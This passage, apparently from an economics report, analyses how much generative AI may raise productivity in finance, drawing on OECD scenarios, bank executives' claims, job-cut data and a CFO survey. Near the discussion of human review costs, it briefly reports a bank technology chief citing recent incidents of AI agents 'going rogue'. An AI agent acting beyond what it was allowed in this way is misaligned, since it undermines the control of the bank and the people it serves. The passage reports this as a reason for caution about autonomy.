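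The outlook is better for the five exposed industries together. A 14.4% gain across all of them would add 0.34 points a year to national TFP, or about 0.5 points to labour productivity with the usual multiplier of 1.5 for new investment. In their abstract for the American Economic Association session, the OECD economists project larger effects, of up to 3 percentage points in ICT, finance and professional services. They describe the gains as cumulative, but the figure fits their other work only as an annual rate. At 3% a year, finance would add 0.24 points to national TFP growth, and the five industries together would add 0.75.

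If no other industries contributed, these industries would need large productivity gains to meet even a cautious forecast. Economists at the forecasting firm Oxford Economics expect generative AI to make the US economy about 3.5% more productive over the next decade, or about 0.34 points a year. *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact* (Santaniello and Moroz, 2026) places this towards the low end of published estimates. Finance alone would need gains of 4.3% a year to supply it. The five exposed industries together would need 1.4% a year, which is the top of the range from the OECD's inputs.

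### If finance shrinks as it improves

The table holds finance at 8% of GDP for ten years, so it leaves out the Baumol effect, which could shrink that share if financial services became much cheaper. A small model in the appendix by Filippucci and colleagues can be used to estimate how much this omission matters.

The gains in finance would have to be larger if demand for financial services responds weakly to price. Suppose that only finance, which is 8% of the economy, becomes more productive, and that a 10% fall in the relative price of its services leads customers to buy only about 5% more of them relative to everything else. Finance would then need productivity gains of 7.6% a year, instead of 6.25%, to add 0.5 points a year to national growth if workers can move freely to other industries. If they cannot move, it would need 9.8%.

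Finance adds less to national growth if its workers stay as its productivity rises. It then produces far more than customers want at current prices, and prices must fall steeply before anyone buys the extra output. Workers who leave can produce things that people want more. If no workers moved, finance could add at most 0.84 points a year over the decade even if its productivity became infinite, so the 1.0-point target would be impossible.

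The weak response of demand to lower prices is an assumption, and it did not hold for computers. TFP in US computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, according to a presentation by Filippucci and colleagues, while the industry's share of value added fell only from 2.2% to 1.7%. Buyers responded to lower prices by buying many more computers. The industry's TFP grew about 20% a year, so with about 2% of the economy it added roughly 0.4 percentage points a year to national TFP growth. A small industry can therefore drive national growth, but computer manufacturing did so through one of the fastest productivity improvements on record.

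Demand for finance probably responds less to lower prices. A family that needs one mortgage will not take out a second because the paperwork has become cheaper. Demand could grow more for services that many people now go without, such as financial advice for savers with little money. The OECD economists also expect weak responses in some other exposed industries, and *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* gives legal services and accounting as examples.

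### How much of the forecast growth comes from exposed industries?

In the OECD's formula, if every industry adopts AI at the same rate, an industry's contribution depends on its share of GDP times its exposure. This makes it possible to estimate how much of the gain in each US scenario comes from finance and how much from the exposed group.

The low scenario adds 0.25 points a year to TFP, or about 2.5% over ten years. Dividing that 2.5% by the 30% task-level gain and the 23% adoption rate gives an average exposure of about 36% across the economy. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, put the OECD's average at 35%, so the estimate looks sound. The five exposed industries make up 25% of GDP and have an exposure of about 50%, so they account for 12.5 of the 36 points, or about 35% of the gain.

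| OECD scenario for the United States | Main assumptions | From the five exposed industries | From finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low adoption | 23% adoption, language model alone | about 35% | about 11% |
| High adoption | 40% adoption, added software | about 40% | about 13% |
| Uneven adoption | 40% on average, faster in exposed industries | 55% to 70% | about 20% |
| With robotics | 40% adoption, physical tasks exposed too | falls towards 25% | falls towards 8% |

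The figures for the uneven scenario are based on gains of 15% to 20% in the exposed industries and exclude losses from the Baumol effect. The robotics figures are for a hypothetical case in which AI could help equally with all work.

In the two scenarios with uniform adoption, most of the gain comes from outside the exposed group. Real estate, education, retail and health care rank just below it in exposure, and together they make up a large part of the economy. Many tasks in a hospital or a shop involve records, orders or letters, even though most of the work there is physical or face to face.

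If the five exposed industries gained nothing, the high scenario's forecast would fall from 0.6 points a year to about 0.36. If only finance gained nothing, it would fall by about an eighth, to about 0.52. Large gains from time savings therefore depend on the exposed industries as a group, but much less on finance alone.

The OECD economists also studied a more extreme scenario, modelled on the computer boom, in which only a few industries make very large gains. Their descriptions of it differ. The presentation by Filippucci and colleagues assumes a 100% gain on exposed tasks in the three most exposed industries, led by finance. With 50% exposure and 40% adoption, finance would gain 20% and add about 0.15 points a year before any Baumol effect. *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* describes the assumption as 100% TFP growth in four industries. Finance would then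 double its productivity and add almost 0.6 points. In this scenario the Baumol effect removes a third of the national gain, because demand responds weakly and workers cannot change industries.

### Growth that depends less on finance

AI could also raise national growth in ways that need no large gain in finance at home.

#### Robots

If AI made robots much more capable, farms, factories and building sites could gain too. The OECD's robotics scenario keeps the 30% gain and the 40% adoption rate but extends exposure to physical tasks. If every task in the economy were exposed, TFP would rise by 12% over ten years, or about 1.1 points a year, and the five exposed industries would account for only a quarter of that rise. Filippucci and colleagues find that spreading gains across more of the economy raises the national total, and no Baumol effect arises because no large part of the economy falls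 behind.

This scenario depends on robotics, which the exposure scores do not measure. *AI Meets Trade* leaves robots out because Filippucci and colleagues consider it uncertain how far progress in generative AI will lead to robotics breakthroughs in the near term.

#### Faster innovation

Time savings raise the level of productivity once. Baily, Byrne and colleagues compare technologies with this one-time effect to the light bulb, which raised output per hour as it spread but not after that. They contrast it with the electric dynamo, which led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which made research more productive. They argue that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, although they think it is too early to be confident about its effect on productivity.

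Bontadini and colleagues estimate what the microscope's kind of effect could be worth. They divide the economy into a part that creates commercial knowledge, such as software, research and designs, and a part that uses this knowledge to make everything else. AI can raise growth through both:

- The producers of knowledge become more efficient. This raises national productivity by their gain times their share of the economy.
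- Other firms, including banks, get more and better software for each worker, which is a form of capital deepening.

Their central estimate is that AI will add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. Knowledge production makes up about 10% to 15% of GDP, so it would need TFP growth of 3.3% to 5% a year to add 0.5 points by the first route alone. The second route lowers that requirement. Finance would take part mainly by using better software, and the growth would not depend on how much time loan officers save.

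The evidence for this is stronger for software than for AI. US labour productivity in non-farm business grew 0.8% a year from 2012 to 2017 and 2.0% a year from 2017 to 2024. Bontadini and colleagues attribute half of the later growth, and half of the acceleration, to software and software research, and treat this as an early sign of AI. But most of that period came before ChatGPT, and firms bought plenty of software unrelated to AI. The figures show that software can add a full percentage point a year, so the forecast is plausible but not confirmed.

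In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, faster research has almost no effect by 2030, while Bontadini and colleagues extrapolate from recent investment in software and other knowledge to a long-run growth rate with no fixed date. Someone can therefore expect large gains from innovation but little of that gain this decade.

#### Gains from abroad

A country can also benefit from importing cheaper financial services. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci and colleagues combine the industry gains with a model of world trade to forecast the effect on real income per person. At a medium pace of adoption, AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year, depending on the country, with the United States, Switzerland, the UK and Luxembourg near the top. Imports account for up to half of the total gain in the OECD's Latin American and Central and Eastern European members.

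For a country that exports financial services, the same mechanism works in reverse. If banks and insurers everywhere become more productive, the world price of their services falls, and foreign customers receive part of the gain. If a British insurer became 10% more productive, British incomes could rise by less than the full value of that gain. Not adopting AI would still be worse. When the economists simulate one country at a time going without AI while all others adopt it, that country still gets cheaper imports but loses export sales to more productive competitors. The loss is greatest for countries that compete in knowledge-intensive services.

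### Has finance ever grown this fast?

In some years, finance has grown at close to the required rates. Its real value added rose 5.7% from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026). Some of that rise may have come from more hours of work rather than more output per hour. To contribute 0.5 percentage points to national growth, finance would need an additional 6.25% growth in output per hour every year for ten years.

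#### The boom of the late 1990s

The best precedent is the late 1990s, the last time a new information technology raised US growth. The McKinsey Global Institute's *US Productivity Growth, 1995–2000* (2001) attributed almost all of the net acceleration in labour productivity to six industries: wholesale trade, retail trade, securities trading, semiconductors, computer manufacturing and telecoms. Many other industries had also bought large amounts of IT, but their gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

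Securities trading contributed about a quarter of a percentage point a year to the acceleration, more than the OECD's inputs imply for all of finance today. Online trading let brokers handle many more orders with few extra employees, but those orders came from a booming stock market. Without the boom, the same systems would have produced a smaller rise in output or a larger cut in staff.

Retail banks also spent heavily on computers in those years, yet their productivity growth slowed. They used some of the money to join up the systems of merged banks and some to collect more information about customers, and neither necessarily produced more banking per hour. Customers also gained convenience that official output figures partly missed. Still, the banks' experience is a reason not to treat spending on a technology, or even widespread use of it, as evidence of a productivity gain.

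The boom also shows that a few industries can drive national growth. But the largest contributions came from wholesale and retail trade, neither of which is among the five industries most exposed to AI. Competition in wholesale and retail forced many firms to copy the methods of the best ones.

#### The cost of finance over a century

Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, looked at a much longer period in *Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?* (2015). He calculated the *unit cost* of finance, which is the total that households and firms pay for financial services in fees and interest margins, divided by the value of the loans, shares, deposits and other assets that the industry handles. If savers earn 3% on their deposits and borrowers pay 5%, for example, the unit cost of that lending is 2% a year.

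The unit cost of finance stayed at roughly 1.5% to 2% of assets for about 130 years. Telephones, mainframe computers and the internet all arrived in that time, but none brought a large, lasting fall. Finance's share of US income grew after 1980 mainly because it handled more assets, and the unit cost did not fall to offset the increase.

The unit cost of finance stayed flat over the century while incomes in finance rose, so productivity, measured as the real value of the assets handled per worker, must have risen about as fast as those incomes. But the record contains no long period in which productivity in finance clearly grew faster than the incomes of the people and firms supplying it. If AI raised productivity by an extra 6.25% a year for a decade and competition passed the whole gain on to customers, a unit cost of 2% would fall to about 1.1%. No fall of that size occurred in the period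 that Philippon studied.

This comparison calls for caution for two main reasons. Banks might keep a productivity gain as profit or pay it out in bonuses, and then the unit cost would stay flat even though each loan took less work. The mix of customers and services also changes. Lending to a young company takes more work than lending the same amount to an established one, and Philippon found that such changes matter for the measured cost.

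Later work has not overturned the finding. In *The FinTech Opportunity* (2016), Philippon reported that the unit cost had fallen only slightly since the 2008 financial crisis. *The Growth of Finance* (2013), by Robin Greenwood and David Scharfstein of Harvard Business School, had already provided part of an explanation. Fees on ordinary mutual funds had fallen, but investors had moved money into hedge funds and private equity, which charge much more, so the average cost of managing a dollar changed little.

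## What do banks say AI has done for them so far?

Banks report large gains from AI in some kinds of work, mostly programming, customer service and document handling. The gains look much smaller as a share of everything a bank does, and almost no bank has put a dollar figure on what AI has saved or earned it.

### Claims from the largest US banks

Several of the most quoted figures come from a Goldman Sachs investor conference in New York on 9 December 2025, which AI News covered in *Wall Street's AI gains are here* (2025). Others appear in The Next Web's *Wall Street's six largest banks cut 15,000 jobs*, an article on first-quarter 2026 results.

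| Bank | Speaker and date | Gain | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Marianne Lake, head of consumer banking, December 2025 | Productivity growth of about 6%, up from 3% | Areas that use AI |
| JPMorgan Chase | Lake, December 2025 | 40% to 50%, eventually | Operations staff |
| Wells Fargo | Charlie Scharf, chief executive, early 2026 | 30% to 35% more efficient | Engineering teams, when coding |
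| Citigroup | Gonzalo Luchetti, incoming finance chief, December 2025 | 9% | Software development |
| Bank of America | Brian Moynihan, chief executive, early 2026 | 30% less labour, equal to 2,000 engineers | Coding |
| Goldman Sachs | David Solomon, chief executive, January 2026 | No figure | Six operating processes |

JPMorgan's 6% figure is the broadest and the hardest to interpret, because neither article explains how the bank measures productivity or over what period. Lake most likely meant that output per worker in those areas now grows by about 6% a year instead of 3%. If annual productivity growth rose by 3 percentage points across all of US finance, national growth would rise by 0.24 points. But the 6% applies only where the bank uses AI, and managers presumably started with the work that suited it best. There is also no comparison group, so the figure includes the effect of any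 other improvement in those departments, such as better ordinary software.

Banks' claimed coding gains range from 9% to 35%, probably in part because definitions differ. Writing code is only part of developing software, which also involves planning, testing and approval. FXC Intelligence, a payments research firm, reviewed the public statements of 13 large US and European banks up to mid-2026 and put their coding gains at 5% to 20% of the whole development process.

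Moynihan's figure is the largest of the coding claims, since producing the same code with 30% less labour means 43% more output per hour. But 2,000 engineers are fewer than 1% of Bank of America's 213,000 employees. Wells Fargo has not reduced its number of programmers. Its gain is more software, and the value of that gain depends on what the software does.

Bank of America also reports that Erica, its virtual assistant, saves the equivalent of 11,000 full-time positions, or about 5% of its workforce. This figure seems to assume that employees would otherwise have answered all the same queries, but many customers who ask an app for their balance would never have phoned. A newer tool, EricaAssist, helps more than 18,000 customer service employees during calls. It shortens the average call by nearly a minute, according to Kell (2026) in *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI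 in AI*. The productivity gain is hard to judge without the usual length of a call, because saving a minute would let an employee take 14% more calls if they last eight minutes but 33% more if they last four. FXC Intelligence repeatedly found that banks state a saving without revealing how long the task took before or how often anyone does it.

Some of the time savings that banks report are tiny relative to the size of the bank. ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street banks cut 5000 jobs even as they notched record profits* (2026) reports that Citigroup executives said in April 2026 that AI was saving the bank's trading teams some 1,700 hours of work a month. That is the working time of about eleven people at a bank with 224,000 employees. By September, 87% of Citigroup's staff had adopted Stylus, its tool for summarising and translating documents, but that figure doesn't measure productivity gains.

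Goldman Sachs has given the least detail. Solomon said in January 2026 that the bank was making good progress but declined to elaborate, CIO Dive reported. In October, finance chief Denis Coleman told investors that Goldman should be able to grow without spending as much on staff as it once did. One of his examples was financing clients' share trading, where revenue had risen 96% in a year. But he attributed that rise mostly to the bank's "financial resources and risk appetite", according to Butcher in *Goldman Sachs euphemistically explained yesterday why banking careers aren't what they used*.

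Banks' public statements may exaggerate AI's effect on productivity and understate its effect on jobs. Executives choose which numbers to show investors, and they have good reasons to pick flattering ones. All 13 banks in FXC Intelligence's review use AI for coding and for writing and analysis, but 11 have published gains for coding and only six for writing and analysis. Gains in coding are easier to track and to explain on an earnings call, and banks are unlikely to mention projects that saved nothing. On jobs, Scharf said in December 2025 that most bank bosses were afraid to admit that headcount would fall.

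### How a gain on a task reaches the accounts

Investors often judge a bank by its *efficiency ratio*, which is its operating costs divided by its revenue. A lower ratio is better. Suppose a bank has revenue of 100 and costs of 60, including 35 for staff. Operations employees, who process payments, open accounts and correct errors, make up 15% of the staff costs, or 5.25. AI then raises their output per hour by 40%, the low end of Lake's forecast:

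- The same work takes 1 ÷ 1.4 = 71.4% of the hours, a saving of 28.6%.
- That saves 28.6% × 5.25 = 1.5 in staff costs.
- Total costs fall from 60 to 58.5, and the efficiency ratio falls from 60% to 58.5%.

A 40% productivity gain among operations staff has cut the bank's costs by 2.5%. This saving requires the bank to reduce its paid hours. If all the operations staff stay and have no extra work, costs do not fall.

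The bank must also pay for the technology. Kell cites an estimate by the consultancy BCG that financial institutions would invest 2% of their revenue in AI in 2026. In the example, that is 2, more than the 1.5 saved in operations. Banks are not necessarily losing money on AI, because the same spending pays for gains in other departments and some of it may replace older software. JPMorgan's technology budget for 2026 is $19.8 billion, up about $2 billion from 2025. The increase is about 1% of JPMorgan's revenue at its third-quarter pace, although not all of it goes to AI.

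The effect on national growth is small too. If operations staff also work 15% of the bank's hours, total hours fall by 4.3% and output per hour rises by 4.5%. This happens to match the low end of the ten-year gain for finance calculated from the OECD's inputs, which would add about 0.04 percentage points a year to US growth. Even if every employee in finance became 40% more productive over a decade, the gain would be less than half of the 83% needed to add 0.5 points a year to growth.

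Banks' accounts show little sign of savings so far. Of the 13 banks, only Société Générale's operating costs fell consistently year on year after the second quarter of 2025. FXC Intelligence also found little evidence that any savings had gone straight into technology budgets. Technology costs grew faster than staff costs at only about half of the banks that report both.

The banks that talked most about AI in their earnings calls also tended to have faster growth in staff costs, perhaps because they were hiring expensive specialists. Thirteen banks are too few to support a firm conclusion, though *The biggest AI spenders are hiring more, too* (Crosman, 2026) reported a similar pattern among companies in general. Rising costs do not rule out a productivity gain, because a bank that is winning customers may need to spend more even as each transaction takes less work. But outsiders cannot yet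 detect such a gain by looking at costs.

### Job cuts and record profits

Bank headcount is easier to check than productivity, and it has been falling. The six largest US banks (JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley) cut about 10,600 jobs in 2025, the most since 2016, and ended the year with 1.09 million employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Eliminated 10,600 Jobs Last Year, Most Since 2016* (2026).

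A larger figure, 15,000 job cuts, spread in April 2026. Miami Herald's *Job Cuts Driven by AI Are Rising on Wall Street*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reported that the six banks had made $47 billion in quarterly profit, up 18%, "while shedding 15,000 employees", but did not give the period for the job losses. The Next Web put all 15,000 in the first quarter of 2026. That is almost certainly wrong, because a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor counted just over 5,000 cuts in that quarter, compared with 707 in the same quarter of 2025. Subtracting those 707 from the 2025 total leaves about 9,900 for the rest of that year, and adding the 5,000 gives roughly 15,000. The figure therefore most likely covers the twelve months to March 2026, and would be about 1.4% of the banks' staff.

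Job cuts then sped up. In the second quarter of 2026, all of the six banks except JPMorgan cut jobs, by more than 10,000 in total. That was the largest quarterly fall since at least early 2020, according to *交易业务狂赚也挡不住“瘦身潮”!美国大型银行裁员速度创六年新高 AI成关键推手* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

These cuts total about 25,000 jobs in 18 months, or a little over 2% of the workforce. If output had stayed the same, output per worker would have risen by about 1.6% a year. If AI had caused all the cuts and the rest of finance had matched them, they would have added about 0.13 percentage points a year to US growth. Any gains from doing more business with the same staff would be additional.

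#### How many of the cuts are due to AI?

Press accounts disagree on how much the banks credit AI. The New York Times article reported that all six banks credited AI to some degree with helping to cut jobs, while Bloomberg reported that week that no executive had linked the reductions to AI. Moynihan attributed 1,000 departures at Bank of America, a fifteenth of the 15,000, to "eliminating work and applying technology", and repeatedly said that the technology was AI.

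JPMorgan shows how AI could change a bank's mix of jobs without reducing its headcount. By early 2026 it had 4% fewer people in operations and 2% fewer in support functions, but 4% more in jobs that deal with clients or bring in revenue, and its total stayed at about 318,500. *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026) reports that other banks have frozen hiring in some areas as they deploy AI.

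By the first quarter of 2026, Wells Fargo's headcount had fallen for 23 quarters in a row, a run that began in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The bank shrank from 275,000 employees in 2019 to about 210,000 in late 2025, or by about 4% a year. McMurray's *Wells Fargo is "immensely bullish" on AI... kind of* reports that the decline sped up to 8% in the year to September 2026. AI may explain some of the faster decline, but Scharf, the bank's CEO, had said in December that AI had not yet reduced headcount, and that the bank's budgets already assumed a smaller workforce in 2026 before AI's full effect.

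Citigroup is part-way through a restructuring that aims to cut 20,000 jobs by the end of 2026. It also plans to list Banamex, its Mexican retail bank, as a separate company, which would reduce Citigroup's headcount by tens of thousands more without changing anyone's productivity. Recent layoffs hit teams in regulatory reporting, risk, compliance and fraud detection, according to *Citi's 2026 layoffs have been more frequent and widespread than we thought* (Butcher, 2026). AI can do some of that work. But chief executive Jane Fraser said in January that much of the bank's overhaul of its systems and controls was complete, so the bank may just have needed fewer people for that project.

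Goldman's headcount fell by 800, or 2%, in the year to September 2026. Butcher points out in *Goldman Sachs cut some jobs last week. It's that time of year* that the bank normally cuts 3% to 4% of its staff each year and then hires new graduates.

#### Where the profits came from

The banks' record profits are even weaker evidence of gains from AI. The six banks earned $47.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, helped by higher revenue from trading bonds and shares as the war in Iran unsettled markets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Cut 5,000 Jobs in Most Profitable Quarter* (2026). The 18% increase in profit was worth about $7 billion. If each of the 15,000 departed employees had cost $150,000 a year, their departure would have saved about $560 million a quarter, less than a tenth of that increase.

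Third-quarter results showed how much these profits depend on trading. Goldman's revenue from trading shares jumped 72%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. banks post mixed Q3 results* (2026), so its 29% rise in profit, from $4.1 billion to $5.29 billion, with 2% fewer staff is not clear evidence of a productivity gain. JPMorgan, whose executives have made some of the boldest claims for AI, missed analysts' profit forecasts for the first time in nearly three years because its bond traders had a slow quarter, according to Sweet's *Big banks post strong Q3 profits* (2026). *Banks have never had it this good* (Vigna, 2026) attributes the record profits of mid-2026 to a hot credit cycle, when borrowing is strong and few loans go bad.

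### European and Asian banks

The Swiss bank UBS says that Red, its in-house AI assistant, saves the average employee 80 minutes a week, or 3.3% of a 40-hour week. This figure is more useful than most because it covers all uses of the tool, so readers do not have to guess how often each task comes up. If employees used the saved time as productively as the rest of their week, output per hour would rise by about 3.4%.

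Elsewhere in Europe, banks report job cuts and savings targets more often than gains from AI. Barclays expected to spend around $400 million in the last quarter of 2026 on cost measures that include cutting 5,000 jobs, 60% of them in support functions. Butcher reports in *Only Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Nomura didn't mention cost cuts* that HSBC, BNP Paribas and UBS were all finishing their own cost programmes. UBS has also been absorbing Credit Suisse, which it bought in 2023, and this would allow large savings without any AI.

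Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that does much of its business in Asia, has been more open about replacing people. Its chief executive, Bill Winters, said in 2026 that the bank would cut some jobs and replace "lower-value human capital" with investment. He later apologised for the remark.

Forecast job cuts are much larger than the cuts so far. Morgan Stanley expects 35 large European banks to lose 200,000 jobs by 2030, about 10% of their workforce, according to 金融界's *彭博：未来3-5年全球银行业或裁20万人，后台岗位最危险* (2026). If those banks kept producing as much as before, output per worker would rise by 11%. That gain is within the 4.5% to 14.4% range from the OECD's inputs for US finance, but it would arrive in about half the time.

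The consultancy McKinsey reported in September 2026 that some leading institutions in China had achieved net productivity gains of 15% to 20% in priority uses of AI, according to *AI席卷而来，留给银行布局的时间不多了* (姜, 2026). The average gain across Chinese banking is probably much lower, because the figure covers only selected uses at some leading institutions.

### Why banks expect more from AI agents

Most of the AI tools that banks have given their staff help one person with one task, whereas an *AI agent* carries out a series of steps on its own. Opening a business account, for example, involves collecting documents, checking identities, screening names against sanctions lists and entering the results in several systems. A tool that summarises one of the documents saves a few minutes, but an agent that handled the whole sequence could remove most of the work and the waiting between steps, leaving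 employees to deal with unusual cases.

Citigroup is examining how it could use AI in more than 50 of its largest and most complex processes, including customer checks and loan underwriting. Goldman Sachs is working with Anthropic on AI agents that account for trades and vet new clients. PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026) cites a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which about half of banks were testing agents in June 2026. Banks' results so far therefore come mostly from simpler tools and could understate what AI will do for them.

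McKinsey's estimate of the potential is much larger than anything banks have reported. In November 2026 it estimated that AI could cut the industry's operating costs by 20%, according to Rizhok (2026), in *ШІ може скоротити витрати банків на 20%*. Rizhok added that the effect on banks' results had been limited because most banks used AI mainly to make individual specialists more efficient. In the example bank, a 20% cut would save 12 out of 60 in operating costs, which is eight times the gain in operations and a third of the staff bill.

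This is a consultancy's estimate of what could happen, and McKinsey sells banks advice on how to achieve it. The firm had already given a figure of up to 20% in its 2025 review of the industry. According to Banking Dive, that figure was for savings after costs, and McKinsey expected competition to make banks pass these savings on to customers.

McKinsey's *Global Banking Annual Review 2026* (Dallerup, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) reports that banks spend more on technology than the next four sectors combined, yet have lagged in productivity. Banks added call centres, websites and mobile apps but kept most of their branches, so they paid for the old system and the new ones at once. They could repeat the mistake if they add AI without removing anything.

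Costs across the global banking industry fell from 1.31% of assets in 2024 to 1.23% in 2025, and *Global Banking Annual Review 2026* (Kapoor, Ledbetter and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a further fall towards 1.2%. But the ratio also falls when assets grow faster than costs. The deposits, loans and investments that banks handle grew by more than 6% in 2025, so the fall is not evidence of savings from AI.

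Free Press Journal's *Banks Could Nearly Triple Their AI Investments In Three Years* (2026) reports a McKinsey estimate that banks could recover an investment in AI agents within ten months and earn 2.9 times the outlay over three years. If that is right, banks that moved from testing agents to using them widely in 2026 should report clearly lower costs, or much more business at the same cost, by the end of 2027.

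How much banks save with AI agents will depend heavily on supervision. In McKinsey's example of a customer-service task, human review makes up 70% to 75% of an agent's variable running costs. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, make up another 20% to 25%, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Estimates Human Review Makes Up Most Variable Costs* (2026). Halving the price of tokens would cut those costs by only 10% to 12.5%, while halving the amount of review would cut them by more than a third. But banks may be slow to reduce review. Hari Gopalkrishnan, Bank of America's technology chief, told Kell that recent incidents of agents going rogue had vindicated his caution about letting them act on their own.

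## What do surveys and independent studies of financial firms find?

Surveys of many firms are less selective than banks' own statements because they include firms that have gained nothing from AI. In the most detailed survey, US finance executives' answers imply that AI raised revenue per worker by about 0.8% in 2025. Researchers have also tried to measure AI's effect from financial firms' accounts, but their results are too weak to confirm or refute that figure.

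### The Duke and Federal Reserve survey

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 senior financial executives, mostly chief financial officers. About 600 belong to the panel of The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs every quarter with the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. The others came through Nasdaq, Duke's alumni network and a professional association of financial executives. They answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so their experience was with the AI models firms used in 2025.

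According to the *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), the response rate was 24% for the full panel and 45% for those who had answered at least one survey in the previous two years. Executives with nothing to report about AI may have been less likely to reply, which would push the averages up.

The median firm in the sample is far smaller than the banks in the news, with 118 employees and $46 million in revenue. Only 22% of firms have 500 employees or more. Finance and insurance is among the four largest industry groups, and its results are simple averages, so a small insurance broker counts as much as a big bank. For national totals, the economists apply two sets of weights. One matches the mix of firms to Census data by sector and size, and the other gives more influence to firms with more employees.

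In 2025, 59% of finance firms had invested in AI, compared with 66% of firms in other high-skill services, a group that includes software, law, health care and education. The executives expected those shares to rise to 82% and 91% in 2026. The median firm across all industries spent only about $2,000 on AI in 2025 and planned to spend $35,000 in 2026.

Executives estimated how much AI had changed output per worker at their firm by picking a range, such as 1% to 5%. The economists used the midpoint as the *stated* gain. They also calculated an *implied* gain from the executives' estimates of how much AI had changed revenue and employment.

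| Gain in output per worker from AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, all industries | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied, all industries | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Implied, finance | about 0.8% | above 2% |

The implied gain expected for 2026 was 3.3% among finance firms that had invested in AI or planned to. Implied gains in 2025 were lowest, at about 0.4%, in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services such as retail and transport.

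A minority of firms account for these averages. At least half of the executives reported no gain for 2025, and at least three quarters of firms had no implied gain.

### Why the implied gain is smaller than the stated one

The implied gain is a subtraction:

*Implied productivity gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI*

If an executive believes that AI raised an insurer's revenue by 1% and reduced its staff by 0.5%, that implies revenue per worker rose by about 1.5%. In every sector, including finance, gains calculated this way are smaller than those executives stated directly.

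Baslandze and colleagues think revenue probably lags behind the improvement in the work. A bank that builds a better app in March may not win many customers with it until the following year. In each sector, the gain executives stated for 2025 is close to the implied gain they expected for 2026, which fits a delay of about a year. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, so the match shows only that their answers are consistent.

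*How Might AI Change the Workplace?*, a summary for the Atlanta Fed by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, adds that executives seem to have a broad idea of productivity that includes smoother workflows and better organisation. Such improvements can be real without raising revenue.

The answer ranges could also explain some of the gap. Suppose AI lets a bank raise revenue by 0.8% and cut staff by 0.8%. Its finance chief would answer "little to no change" to both questions, so the implied gain would be zero. But output per worker would have risen by 1.6%. If asked about that directly, the finance chief would choose the 1% to 5% range, and the economists would record the midpoint, 3%. They found that the gap remains when they use the bottom or top of each range instead, but using those values would not necessarily remove this effect.

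The implied gain is the better guide to national growth because it excludes time savings that never reach a customer. But it depends on how well executives can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed that year. The economists show that panel members predict their own sales, prices and wages fairly well. Nobody can check the members' estimates of AI's effect in the same way, because there is no record of how each firm would have done without it.

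### Where the extra revenue comes from

A firm's revenue can rise without its industry producing more. An insurer could use AI to find customers who are unlikely to switch and charge them more. A bank could use it to target advertisements and win mortgage customers from a rival, whose revenue then falls by as much. Both firms would report a gain from AI, although the country would have no more insurance or mortgages than before.

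Revenue can also fail to reflect productivity gains. If AI cuts the cost of processing a loan and competition forces every bank to lower its fees, customers benefit but revenue per worker may not rise.

The survey offers some evidence on which of these matters more. Among firms that invested in AI, those that put a high priority on reaching or serving customers had implied gains 0.8 points larger in 2025 than those that did not, and the difference was the same for developing or improving products. Firms that wanted to cut labour costs had no clear advantage. Better products are a gain for the economy, but better marketing may only move customers from one firm to another. When the economists give larger firms more weight, the link between larger gains and a focus on customers weakens, so it seems to come mainly from small firms.

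#### The small role of capital

Baslandze and colleagues also split the implied gain into capital deepening and a remainder. To estimate capital deepening, they multiply the rise in capital per worker that executives attribute to AI by capital's share of income, which they set at 30% for finance. Across all the surveyed firms, capital deepening explains about 15% of the gain. If that share holds in finance, it accounts for roughly 0.12 percentage points of the 0.8% gain. They call the remainder "revenue-based TFP" because it can include higher prices and changes in what firms buy from others, as well as greater efficiency.

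Capital contributes little to the gains because most firms rent their AI. Large firms in the survey planned to spend 55% of their 2026 AI budgets on subscriptions, services and training, and 13% on hardware. In the IT boom of the 1990s, firms bought their own computers, and capital deepening contributed about as much to growth as total factor productivity did.

A share of 15% would lower the multiplier that converts a TFP gain into a labour productivity gain from the usual 1.5 to about 1.2. Investment may catch up later, and much of it is happening at the technology companies that build data centres. Subscription fees also reduce the gain in value added, as in the claims office that rented its AI tool, so a bank's revenue per worker overstates its gain if its software bills have risen.

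By contrast, *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026) cites an analysis of EU firms in which AI adoption raised productivity by 4% through capital deepening, with no loss of jobs. The two findings may concern different kinds of AI, since older systems often required a firm to buy equipment and build its own software.

#### Fewer employees

Part of the gain that finance executives expected for 2026 comes from smaller staffs. They predicted that AI would reduce employment in finance by 1.2% that year, with a margin of error of 0.4 points. This was the largest predicted fall in any of the four sectors, and more than twice the 0.5% that executives predicted for other high-skill services.

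The survey paper converts the 1.2% loss into 111,000 jobs. That implies an industry of about 9.2 million workers, which must include real estate. Finance and insurance alone employ 6.66 million, so a 1.2% loss there would be about 80,000 jobs. For comparison, the six largest US banks cut about 1.4% of their staff in the first half of 2026, for all reasons combined.

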